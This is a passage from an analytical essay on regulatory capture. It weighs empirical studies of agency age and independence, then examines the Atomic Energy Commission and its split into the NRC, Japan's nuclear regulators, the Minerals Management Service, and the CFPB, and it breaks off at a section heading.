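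Weingast's nuclear figures can be read another way. In the mid-1970s, the nuclear regulators asked for average increases of 57 per cent a year for developing standards and 32 per cent for licensing. Congress gave them 41 and 45 per cent, a change that an industry waiting for licences would have wanted. Weingast thought these adjustments were marginal and gave more weight to what Congress left alone, such as a 1971 court ruling that required an environmental impact statement for every new plant. He may be right, but then his conclusion doesn't rest mainly on the budgets. He also had no usable figures from the 1960s, when the nuclear industry was the only organised group involved, so he couldn't compare Congress's behaviour before and after environmental groups arrived. The regulators' age is also unclear, since he calls them new entrants in one chapter and long established in another.

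Zellner tested Bernstein's theory on one regulator, Virginia's State Corporation Commission, which began work in 1903. He treated the commission's budget as a measure of its vitality and collected 34 observations from 1905 to 1971. One version of his equation was

ln B = c₀ − c₁/t + c₂ ln R + c₃ ln A + c₄ ln J + c₅D.

Here B is the commission's budget, t is its age, R is the state's total appropriations, A is the assessed value of the firms it regulated, and J is the number of its duties. D marks the period after 1928, when commissioners had more secure jobs.

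On its own, age accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in the budget. Once Zellner allowed for the other factors, neither age nor job security had a detectable effect. The commission's budget rose by nearly 6 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in state appropriations, and by about 3.5 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in the value of regulated firms. The budget apparently grew because the state was spending more and there was more business to regulate. Zellner therefore rejected Bernstein's theory and kept Stigler's, which predicts no effect of age.

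This is weak evidence against Bernstein, partly because of the term c₁/t. If t counts years, 1/t falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first ten years and only from 0.1 to 0.02 over the next forty. The equation could therefore show an unusual first decade, but it would probably not show the decline in old age that Bernstein predicted. A budget is also an ambiguous measure, because an industry may lobby for more money for an agency it has captured. Zellner himself doubted that a large and growing budget means a commission is doing a good job. The Virginia commission also regulated many kinds of business. Stigler expected such agencies to be harder to capture, so the result may not apply to a regulator with a single industry.

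### Independence in Western Europe

European researchers have mostly studied de facto independence, meaning how freely a regulator acts in practice. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 Western European agencies. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, explain how he scored them. His signs of dependence on politicians included partisan appointments and political influence over the budget. His signs of dependence on industry included staff moving to and from regulated firms, frequent contact with those firms, and an inadequate budget.

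Maggetti used a method called fuzzy-set analysis, which suits samples that are too small for ordinary statistics. Instead of sorting agencies into "independent" and "not independent", the researcher gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to the group. Each agency also gets scores for possible causes, such as being old or having a strong statute. The researcher then looks for two patterns:

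- A cause is **sufficient** if agencies that score high on it also score at least as high on independence.
- A cause is **necessary** if no agency scores higher on independence than it does on the cause.

The method can also test combinations of causes. But it doesn't estimate how much independence an agency gains with each extra year, and the results depend on the researcher's judgment in setting the scores.

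Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent of politicians in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. High independence from politicians was associated with age, and also with the combination of strong formal independence and several "veto players", parties or institutions that must all agree before policy can change. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that agencies may gradually free themselves from politicians as they age.

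Independence from industry followed a different pattern and was highest among agencies that took an active part in European networks of regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti think these networks give an agency expertise and information from its counterparts abroad, as well as allies in a dispute. This is plausible, since an agency that can ask a foreign regulator how a market works depends less on what firms tell it. But the cause could run the other way if regulators that are already independent and well funded have more time for networks. An agency can join a network in its first year, so any protection networks give doesn't depend on age.

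Gilardi and Maggetti also argue that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that depends heavily on politicians should be highly independent of the firms it regulates. Hanretty and Koop (2012) note in *Shall the law set them free?* that dependence on industry may likewise strengthen an agency against politicians. If so, the finding about age is less reassuring than it looks, because an old agency may have escaped political control by moving closer to its industry. The ICC did something like this in 1950, when the railroads helped defeat the president's plan for it.

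The claim is probably too simple, though. Politicians who are friendly to an industry can press an agency to do what the industry wants, and the agency then serves both. An agency with secure funding and a strong reputation could also stay independent of both. Sixteen agencies are too few to show which of these arrangements is most common.

An agency may become less independent from politicians as it ages. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how European politicians gave regulators significant powers over markets such as energy and communications, and later politicised those regulators.

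Even where it lasts, independence may not improve results. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of national competition authorities in Europe had no significant effect on inflation or foreign direct investment. In theory, an independent authority should affect both, by stopping companies from keeping prices artificially high and by making a country more attractive to foreign investors. The test measured formal independence, so independence in practice could still matter. Inflation and investment also depend on so much else that a real effect of competition policy would be hard to see in them.

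### Experience among electricity regulators

The best evidence that regulators improve with experience comes from developing countries. Cubbin and Stern (2004), in *Regulatory Effectiveness*, studied electricity in 28 countries between 1980 and 2001. Governments are tempted to hold electricity prices below cost, especially before an election, which makes investors reluctant to pay for power stations that take decades to earn back their cost. An independent regulator is supposed to reassure investors, but it may need time to prove that it can resist political pressure.

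Cubbin and Stern compared each country with itself over time and allowed for changes in national income, government debt and the size of industry. They estimated how much more generating capacity per person went with having a regulator under an electricity law:

| Age of regulator | Estimated gain in capacity per person |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 9 per cent (not statistically significant) |
| 1–3 years | 19 per cent |
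| Over 3 years | 35 per cent |

The statistics probably overstate how certain these figures are, because each year's capacity depends heavily on the previous year's. A second version of the model, which allowed for this, still estimated a long-run gain of about 26 per cent for regulators older than three years, but showed no clear gain for those aged one to three. A later version of the work, *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006), controlled for privatisation and competition and still found benefits from a regulatory law and better governance.

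None of this shows what happens to regulators at older ages. By 2001, the median age of the autonomous regulators in the sample was just under five years. In one equation, the benefit of regulation peaked at about 15 years, but only Costa Rica had a regulator older than that, so there is very little evidence for the decline afterwards. Cubbin and Stern also found no significant effect on private investment in generation in nine Latin American countries, which counts against the theory that regulators work mainly by reassuring investors.

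Generating capacity is also a poor measure of capture, because a regulator that let electricity companies charge whatever they liked might attract plenty of new power stations. More capacity is good evidence that a regulator has resisted politicians who want cheap electricity before an election, but it is little help in judging whether the regulator can resist the companies.

### Looking for capture itself

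Futurum Careers' *Do industries influence government regulatory agencies?* describes "Capture Revisited", a more recent project that directly studies industry influence. It is led by Eva Heims, a political scientist at the University of York. Like Carpenter and Moss, Heims objects to inferring capture from a possible route to influence, such as the revolving door. She uses process tracing, working out step by step how a suspected cause produced a decision, and then compares cases to see how common each route is.

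Heims found it very difficult to show excessive industry influence even at agencies that critics had publicly accused of capture. Officials made some bad decisions because they had to act when little was known about the subject. Regulators also tended to trust the companies they oversaw, and sometimes failed to consider that a company might behave unethically.

The project's findings suggest why an effect of age might be hard to find, although the project didn't test for one. Limited knowledge is likely to be a bigger problem for a new agency, while trust usually takes time to develop. Both can make decisions too lenient, so a researcher who counted only lenient decisions might see no difference between young and old agencies. It's also debatable whether misplaced trust is an alternative to capture, since it can come close to cultural capture.

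### What these comparisons cannot settle

One problem is survivorship bias, since governments sometimes abolish failing agencies. Suppose governments create ten agencies, industries capture four of them early on, and governments then abolish three of those four. Only one of the seven survivors is captured, so the capture rate has fallen from 40 per cent to 14 per cent although no agency has improved.

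The bias could also run the other way, because a captured agency has a powerful industry to defend it. If industries instead persuade governments to abolish three of the six agencies they failed to capture, four of the seven survivors are captured, or 57 per cent. Old agencies would then look more prone to capture than young ones, again even though no agency had changed. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing which agencies governments abolished and why.

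Age is also hard to separate from the era when an agency was created. In any single year, all the older agencies date from periods when legislators had different ideas about regulation. Weingast notes that research on capture had concentrated on older American agencies that regulated monopoly and competition, while the newer ones mostly dealt with safety and health. In Europe, independent regulators were largely confined to certain sectors, such as financial markets, before they spread widely from the 1990s. Differences between old and young European regulators may therefore partly reflect differences between sectors such as banking and telecoms.

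Following one agency over time avoids this problem, but its circumstances also change as it ages. The consumer movement grew stronger as the FTC grew older, so the agency's change of direction might have happened at any age. Comparing agencies founded in different years would help, but only if there were enough of them in similar industries.

Small samples make these problems worse. In a hypothetical study of eight old and eight young agencies, a researcher might judge six of the old ones and three of the young ones to be independent. Even if age made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the old agencies about one time in six.

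### How far the evidence goes

The evidence is good enough to reject a fixed life cycle in which every regulator ends up serving its industry. It also counts, though less strongly, against the idea that industry controls regulators from the start, because Weingast found that some new agencies responded to consumers and workers as well as firms.

A weaker tendency in either direction is still possible. The electricity results suggest that a new regulator is less effective in its first few years, but not that industry is more likely to capture it. The evidence that older agencies are more vulnerable to capture still comes mostly from individual histories such as the ICC's. If agencies are vulnerable both early and late, a test for only a steady rise or fall could miss the pattern.

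A study could tell these possibilities apart only if it recorded the same kinds of decision, such as fines and licence refusals, from each agency's first year onwards and included agencies that governments later abolished. On the available evidence, a regulator's age alone gives little basis for predicting whether its industry will capture it.

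## Was the Atomic Energy Commission captured from the start, and did splitting it help?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted civilian nuclear power in the United States from 1954 until 1975, as Congress had required by law. Bernstein had warned that regulating an untested technology can be hard to tell apart from promoting it. The AEC often put the growth of nuclear power ahead of unsettled safety questions. It is less clear that it did so because industry had captured it, since there was hardly a nuclear industry for about half of that period.

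### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run the nuclear weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of that year made nuclear technology a government monopoly, so there were no private reactors to regulate. A second Act, in 1954, opened the field to private companies. It required the AEC both to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful nuclear energy and to protect the public from radiation. The AEC was therefore eight years old but new to regulating an industry, and it still ran the weapons programme.

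The 1954 Act came mostly from Cold War rivalry, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), a history published by the AEC's successor. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. Industry did not design this arrangement for itself. Private firms had asked Congress for access to secret technical data, and the Act gave it to them, but most utilities remained cautious about the cost and the danger. By August 1955 only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for a nuclear plant, though even that was more than the AEC had expected.

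But some firms already knew the agency well. Walker (1992) reports in *Containing the Atom* that in 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees, while its contractors employed about 135,000 people on its behalf. One contractor was General Electric, which ran the Hanford weapons complex in Washington State and later became one of the two leading sellers of reactors. AEC officials had therefore dealt with General Electric as a partner for years before they had to regulate its products.

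A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the AEC. Its nine senators and nine representatives handled every atomic energy bill, and the law required the AEC to keep them "fully and currently informed". They were often impatient for more reactors. In 1956 two Democratic members proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed, but afterward the AEC's leaders, who wanted private companies to build the reactors, had to show that companies were doing so.

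### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The panel also doubted that the group could settle the question on its planned schedule.

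In June, while the review was still under way, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' doubts. The AEC refused to show their report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

On 2 August the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. The company could build the reactor, but it would have to resolve the safety questions and obtain a second licence before running it. Commissioner Harold Vance said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," and explained that waiting for better evidence might delay a very important programme.

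Labour unions challenged the permit and won in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow construction near a large city, and that judges could not assume the agency would exceed its powers when the company later asked to operate the plant. The reactor eventually ran, and in 1966 a cooling system fault melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies without releasing radiation, as Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*.

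The permit clearly helped the utilities, but the pressure visible in this episode came from Congress. Strauss mentioned the ceremony to rebut the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, a supporter of publicly owned power, who had just suggested that the company did not intend to build the reactor any time soon. Walker and Wellock describe an agency that found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

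### Insurance and the accident study

Industry pressed its demands more openly over insurance. In 1957 a General Electric manager told the Joint Committee that the company would stop building a reactor unless the government covered part of the cost of an accident. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million of government cover, a figure Senator Clinton Anderson of the Joint Committee had chosen rather arbitrarily.

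Anderson also used the bill, which firms wanted more than any other law, to prevent another dispute like the one over Fermi. He added provisions that gave the safety advisers permanent legal status, made their licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

In the same year, the AEC published an estimate that a very serious accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to Environment and Society's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The damage figure was more than twelve times the combined insurance. A 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion, partly because it assumed a much larger reactor.

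The AEC did not publish the update, and it released the working papers only in 1973, when critics were threatening to sue for them. It had a legitimate reason for caution, because the Brookhaven work did not properly calculate how likely such an accident was, and readers could easily have mistaken a remote possibility for a forecast. But in 1965 Congress was deciding whether to extend the insurance scheme, and legislators had an interest in knowing how large a loss they might be underwriting. Withholding the update suited the companies that sold reactors, but it also suited the AEC, which had itself spent a decade promoting reactors, so the episode is weak evidence of capture by industry.

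### The emergency-cooling hearings

By the late 1960s, companies were designing reactors about five times as powerful as any they had run. An AEC task force reported in 1967 that if a reactor lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling also failed, the molten fuel could break through the containment building. Until then, the AEC had treated that building as the last line of defence. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho, but it moved money from that project to the breeder programme over the complaints of its own regulatory staff and safety advisers.

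Researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971 using an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The tests cast doubt on the calculations the AEC had been using to predict that emergency cooling systems would work, though they did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

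The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly, withholding the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it announced interim requirements before a task force had finished studying the problem. The requirements did burden the industry, since some plants would have to run at lower temperatures and produce less power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the requirements vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

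Public hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. They led to a final rule with small but important changes, and revealed how far the AEC's own experts disagreed. The AEC insisted that its critics had exaggerated the problem. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency acted hastily when it should have openly acknowledged the uncertainty, and that this made the critics' wider accusations more believable.

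### Was industry in charge?

The evidence from the 1950s mostly does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of industry intent. The AEC offered utilities free research and seven years without fuel charges to persuade them to build reactors at all. It would be more accurate to call the AEC an agency that was building an industry and did not want bad news about it than a captured one.

The case that the AEC was captured is stronger after 1965, when firms had more at stake. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and complained bitterly about licensing delays. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. During this period the agency declined to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers. It argued that it had no legal power to do so, and opposed bills granting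 that power unless coal plants had to meet the same rule. It also interpreted a new environmental law so narrowly that in 1971 a federal appeals court said the agency's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act".

But the AEC also did things the industry disliked. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from plants about 100-fold, despite protests from companies. One utility executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition. Complaints like this can be lobbying, so they don't prove a regulator is strict. Still, a consistently captured agency would probably not have proposed the new limits.

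The AEC also changed direction before Congress changed its mandate. James Schlesinger became chairman in 1971, and he and his colleagues decided not to appeal the environmental ruling. That October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". The dual mandate evidently left the agency's leaders some choice about how to balance their duties. But Schlesinger's efforts did not restore public trust, and the cooling hearings damaged it further.

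### The 1974 split and its limits

The idea of separating the AEC's promotional and regulatory work was nearly as old as the dual mandate. The Joint Committee's staff had considered it after the Fermi dispute and advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. By the early 1970s, critics wanted a split because they distrusted the AEC. President Nixon wanted one because, after the Arab oil embargo, he hoped a separate agency would license plants faster.

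President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's promotional work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety.

The main legal change was that officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer overrule a safety decision. But the 1954 Act remained in force, and the AEC's regulatory staff and their work largely moved to the NRC. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reports that four of the first five commissioners also had experience at the AEC.

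The NRC was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water in March 1979 and about half its core melted. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter set up to investigate, criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but no one had collected the information and passed it on.

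The NRC became much stricter after the accident. It stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened the training and testing of operators, and created an office to study problems at working plants. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, although part of that increase may reflect the larger number of reactors.

By the 1990s, plant operators were complaining that the NRC was arbitrary and too strict. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess it, and 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. The figure needs some caution because the respondents worked for regulated firms, but the NRC's inspector general also found that inspectors were unclear about how to focus on the most important safety issues. In 1997, however, Congress's auditors criticized the NRC for tolerating declining performance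 at some plants.

In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight more on measured risk and performance. The NRC was already working on this. It consulted the industry, ran trials at eight reactors and in 2000 introduced a new system that matched its response to how much each problem affected safety. The budget threat makes this look like capture, but a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists also praised the new system, which suggests that it was more than a concession to the industry.

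### The NRC since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with strong bipartisan support, required the NRC to revise its mission statement to reflect the aim of not unnecessarily limiting the safe use of nuclear energy. Since January 2025 the statement has described the agency as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, had similarly feared in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth.

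President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025. He accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ordered it to revise its regulations within 18 months, set deadlines for licensing decisions and cut staff outside reactor licensing. Another order put the NRC's draft rules under White House review, which ended the agency's practice of sharing early drafts with companies and the public. In June the president dismissed a commissioner, the first such dismissal in the NRC's history. More than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 staff left during 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts.

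By August 2026 the NRC had a full commission again. Three of its five members had worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. The new chairman, Ho Nieh, had been a vice president at the plant operator Southern Nuclear, but had also spent more than twenty years at the NRC. He promised that the agency would "not be an impediment to nuclear deployment", and said that enabling nuclear power was neither a shortcut nor a compromise.

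The NRC completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors in March 2026, 21 months before its legal deadline. In July it proposed replacing the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with a graded approach to doses below the legal limits. The proposal would keep the scientific model behind the old rule, which assumes any dose may do harm.

Most of this is political reversal, because elected politicians ordered it openly. Reactor developers had asked Congress for faster licensing, but government and industry have not always wanted the same things. For example, the industry's main trade association supported keeping the existing dose rule for operating plants. Faster reviews aren't necessarily weaker, either. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's planned reactor in 18 months, nine months early, and better methods could explain some of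 the time saved.

But the changes do make capture easier. An agency that has lost more than a sixth of its staff may have to rely more on what applicants tell it. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional role, is also approving experimental reactors again, and NRC staff may observe parts of that process if the company agrees. A company must still satisfy the NRC before operating commercially. Longstreth and colleagues favour quicker licensing and further cuts in procedure, but even they cite the AEC as a warning about what happens when a regulator stops looking independent.

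### Two other splits

Japan reorganised its nuclear regulation in January 2001 by creating the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA was responsible for safety but was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated between the two. NISA was ten years old when a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

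An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, reported in July 2012 that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the site. The company did not fix the problem, and NISA did not force it to. The inquiry called the relationship a typical example of regulatory capture and blamed NISA's position inside the ministry, its lack of expertise and the company's better command of information. This is stronger evidence of capture than there is for the AEC, because the inquiry described how the company and its trade federation had worked to delay or soften new rules. Much of that behaviour began before NISA existed, and NISA inherited the relationship along with its staff.

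In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. Most of its first staff came from NISA, but the law restricted their return to ministries that promoted nuclear power. In July 2013 the authority issued much stricter standards, which utilities had to meet before restarting their reactors. No reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

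The authority has also made some concessions. In 2023 its commissioners voted four to one to accept a government plan that moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the law they administered to one under the industry ministry.

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease offshore areas for drilling, collect the royalties and enforce safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the department divided these tasks among three bodies: the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement for safety, and an office for revenue. It had completed the separation by October 2011.

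Splitting the agency did not give the new safety bureau enough engineers. The presidential commission on the spill had found that the MMS lacked money, training and experience in petroleum engineering, and its inspectors moved to the new bureau with much the same skills. In 2016 Congress's auditors reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The bureau did issue tougher well-control rules that year, but the Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2019. Having a separate safety bureau offered little protection against that political decision because the bureau still answered to the same department.

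### Age or mandate?

The best-known failures happened at very different ages:

| Regulator and event | Years in the job | Tie to promotion |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, Fermi permit (1956) | 2 | Same agency promoted nuclear power |
| AEC, withheld cooling tests (1971) | 17 | Same agency promoted nuclear power |
| NRC, Three Mile Island (1979) | 4 | None in law, but many former AEC staff |
| NISA, Fukushima (2011) | 10 | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
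| MMS, Deepwater Horizon (2010) | 28 | Same agency leased areas and collected royalties |

Age does not explain this pattern. Every regulator in the table had some tie to promotion, which may explain it, but these cases are famous because something went wrong. A fair test would also need agencies with dual mandates that avoided disaster, and separate regulators that failed to prevent one.

Japan offers the closest comparison. NISA and the Nuclear Regulation Authority were both young, oversaw the same companies and shared many staff, yet the authority kept reactors shut for years at great cost to their owners. Moving the regulator out of the industry ministry probably contributed to this, as did the Fukushima accident, which made lenient regulation politically dangerous. The two effects can't be separated. In the United States, the legal split came more than four years before the Three Mile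 Island accident, and the NRC's conduct seems to have changed more after the accident than after the split.

The new regulators' inexperience still did some harm. The AEC had little operating data when it approved Fermi, and the NRC had no good system for learning from malfunctions before Three Mile Island. But the AEC often chose to play down warnings from its own experts, and more experience would not have prevented that. Legislators can also bring promotion back into a regulator's work without merging agencies, as Congress did when it told the NRC to change its mission after nearly fifty years of independence from the promoters.

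## Was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau captured, or overturned by politicians?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) opened in July 2011 to protect Americans who borrow, save or send money. It was strict with banks and lenders from the start, retreated under President Trump, recovered under President Biden, and had almost stopped bringing new cases by 2026. Financial firms wanted and worked hard for many of these retreats. But the big swings followed changes of president, and the evidence fits political reversal better than capture, though a few individual decisions may be exceptions.

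### The gap the bureau had to fill

Before 2010, as many as six federal agencies administered at least sixteen consumer finance laws. The bank regulators among them cared most about keeping banks solvent. Abusive loans can be very profitable, at least for a while, so these regulators had some reason to leave them alone. In its 2010 report on financial reform, the Senate Banking Committee accused the existing agencies of promoting the "short-term profitability" of large banks, mortgage lenders and Wall Street firms.

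The Federal Reserve is the most useful comparison because it was old, respected and financially secure. In 1994 Congress gave it power to ban unfair or deceptive practices by any mortgage lender, including companies that no federal bank regulator examined. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, suggested to Chairman Alan Greenspan that examiners look into the lending companies owned by bank groups, but Greenspan opposed the idea. The Fed tightened its rules for the most expensive loans in 2001 but didn't issue broad rules for subprime mortgages until July 2008, after the market had collapsed.

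The Fed, an established regulator, left most of an important power unused for fourteen years. This doesn't prove that lenders had captured it, since Greenspan distrusted regulation on principle and doubted that examiners would catch much fraud.

The new bureau took eighteen months to issue a rule requiring mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. But Congress had ordered the rule and set a deadline, and the Fed had drafted a proposal before handing the work to the bureau. The new law and the memory of the crisis may explain the difference just as well as the creation of a new agency does.

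### The defences in the 2010 law

Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a consumer agency for financial products in 2007. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created one with a single director, who served a five-year term and whom the president could remove only for cause. The bureau drew its money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses adjusted for inflation, so it didn't need Congress to approve its funding each year. Consumer protection was its main task. It supervised banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size.

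In *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow 2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow explained at the time why features like these might matter. She argued that lawyers paid too much attention to three traditional marks of independence: for-cause protection, leadership by a commission, and exemption from White House review of regulations. These mainly limit the president's control and do less about lopsided pressure in fields such as consumer protection, where firms lobby constantly and the people who benefit from regulation rarely organise. A commissioner the president can't dismiss may still need a budget from legislators the industry has lobbied.

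Barkow therefore looked for "equalizing factors" that could offset industry's advantage. A review of her article in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes several:

- a budget request that goes straight to Congress, without passing through the White House;
- required expertise for an agency's leaders, and limits on their taking jobs with regulated firms;
- enforcement powers shared with other federal agencies or with the states;
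- power to publish information, which can win the agency allies or help people sue.

Barkow compared the bureau, which had several of the newer protections, with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had relied on the traditional ones. The reviewer calls the commission "notoriously ineffective". Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, saw the Dodd-Frank reforms as an unusual chance to test such theories.

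### From Warren to Chopra

The fight over who would run the bureau began before it opened. President Obama put Warren in charge of setting it up but did not nominate her as director, because Republican senators strongly opposed her. In May 2011, 44 of them said they would confirm nobody, from either party, unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. They blocked Richard Cordray, a former Ohio attorney general, that December. Obama appointed him the next month while senators were away, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2013 by 66 votes to 34. The delay helped some firms, because without a director the bureau could not use its full powers over nonbank lenders.

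The Republican demands closely matched what many financial firms wanted. Wilmarth (2011), in *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, describes House bills from early 2011 that would have replaced the director with a five-member commission and made it easier for bank regulators to veto the bureau's rules. His main objection, in passages reprinted by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, is that the veto would return consumer protection to the agencies that had already failed at it. The bills did not become law.

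Under Cordray, the bureau brought its first public case in July 2012, against Capital One, which agreed to refund about $140 million to credit-card customers. By the time he left in November 2017, the bureau estimated that it had won about $12 billion in relief for consumers. In July 2017 it issued a rule barring financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block group lawsuits, but Congress repealed the rule within four months, with Vice President Pence breaking a tie in the Senate.

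Trump then made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, the bureau's acting head. As a congressman, Mulvaney had called the bureau a joke and co-sponsored a bill to abolish it. He requested no money from the Federal Reserve for one quarter, and dropped a case against four online lenders that the bureau had accused of charging up to 950 per cent interest a year. The bureau took about a dozen enforcement actions in 2018, compared with more than fifty in 2015. Yet that April it joined in a $1 billion penalty against Wells Fargo, its largest until then. Mulvaney's successor, Kathy Kraninger, brought more cases, but in 2020 she cancelled a requirement that payday lenders check whether borrowers could repay.

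Biden replaced Kraninger in 2021, and the Senate confirmed Rohit Chopra that autumn. Under Chopra, the bureau announced a $3.7 billion settlement with Wells Fargo in 2022, including more than $2 billion for customers, and tried to cap most credit-card late fees at $8. By the end of 2024, the bureau's total consumer relief had reached roughly $20 billion. These totals depend heavily on a few large cases, and some cases started under one director and ended under another, so the totals are a rough guide to how strict each director was.

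### How the courts changed the bureau

Regulated firms challenged the bureau's independence in court for years. An early challenge came from PHH, a mortgage lender. An administrative judge had ordered it to pay $6.4 million, and Cordray had raised the sum to $109 million. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out that order but upheld the director's job protection. In a separate opinion in *PHH Corp. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Judge Griffith argued that the protection was weak anyway, because presidents could dismiss a director for "inefficiency", a fairly broad ground.

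The protection ended in June 2020 with *Seila Law v. CFPB*. Seila Law, a California firm that the bureau was investigating, argued that the Constitution does not let Congress stop the president from firing a lone agency head at will. The Supreme Court agreed 5–4 but left the rest of the bureau intact. *Trump v. Slaughter* later raised a similar question about commissions.

*Seila Law* sped up both later political swings by ending the director's for-cause protection. Without the ruling, Kraninger could have stayed until December 2023, nearly three years into Biden's term, and Chopra would probably not have become director in 2021. A successor confirmed after Kraninger could have stayed until about the end of 2028, through almost all of Trump's second term. An early resignation like Cordray's could still have changed these dates.

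The Supreme Court did, however, uphold the bureau's funding in May 2024, by seven votes to two. It rejected an argument by a payday lenders' trade association that funding the bureau through the Federal Reserve bypassed Congress's constitutional control of spending. Justice Clarence Thomas, who is often skeptical of federal agencies, wrote that a law need only identify where the money comes from and what it is for.

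Congress could still change the amount. In 2025 Senate Republicans proposed reducing the bureau's funding cap to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian found that this did not qualify for the budget procedure they were using. They settled on lowering the cap from 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 expenses to 6.5 per cent. On the 2025 figures, that would have reduced it from about $823 million to $446 million. The bureau spent $549.6 million in the thirteen months to January 2026, according to *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who oversees the bureau. Even a year's spending at that rate would exceed the new cap, so a future director who wanted a full-sized bureau would need more money from Congress.

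### The attempt to dismantle it

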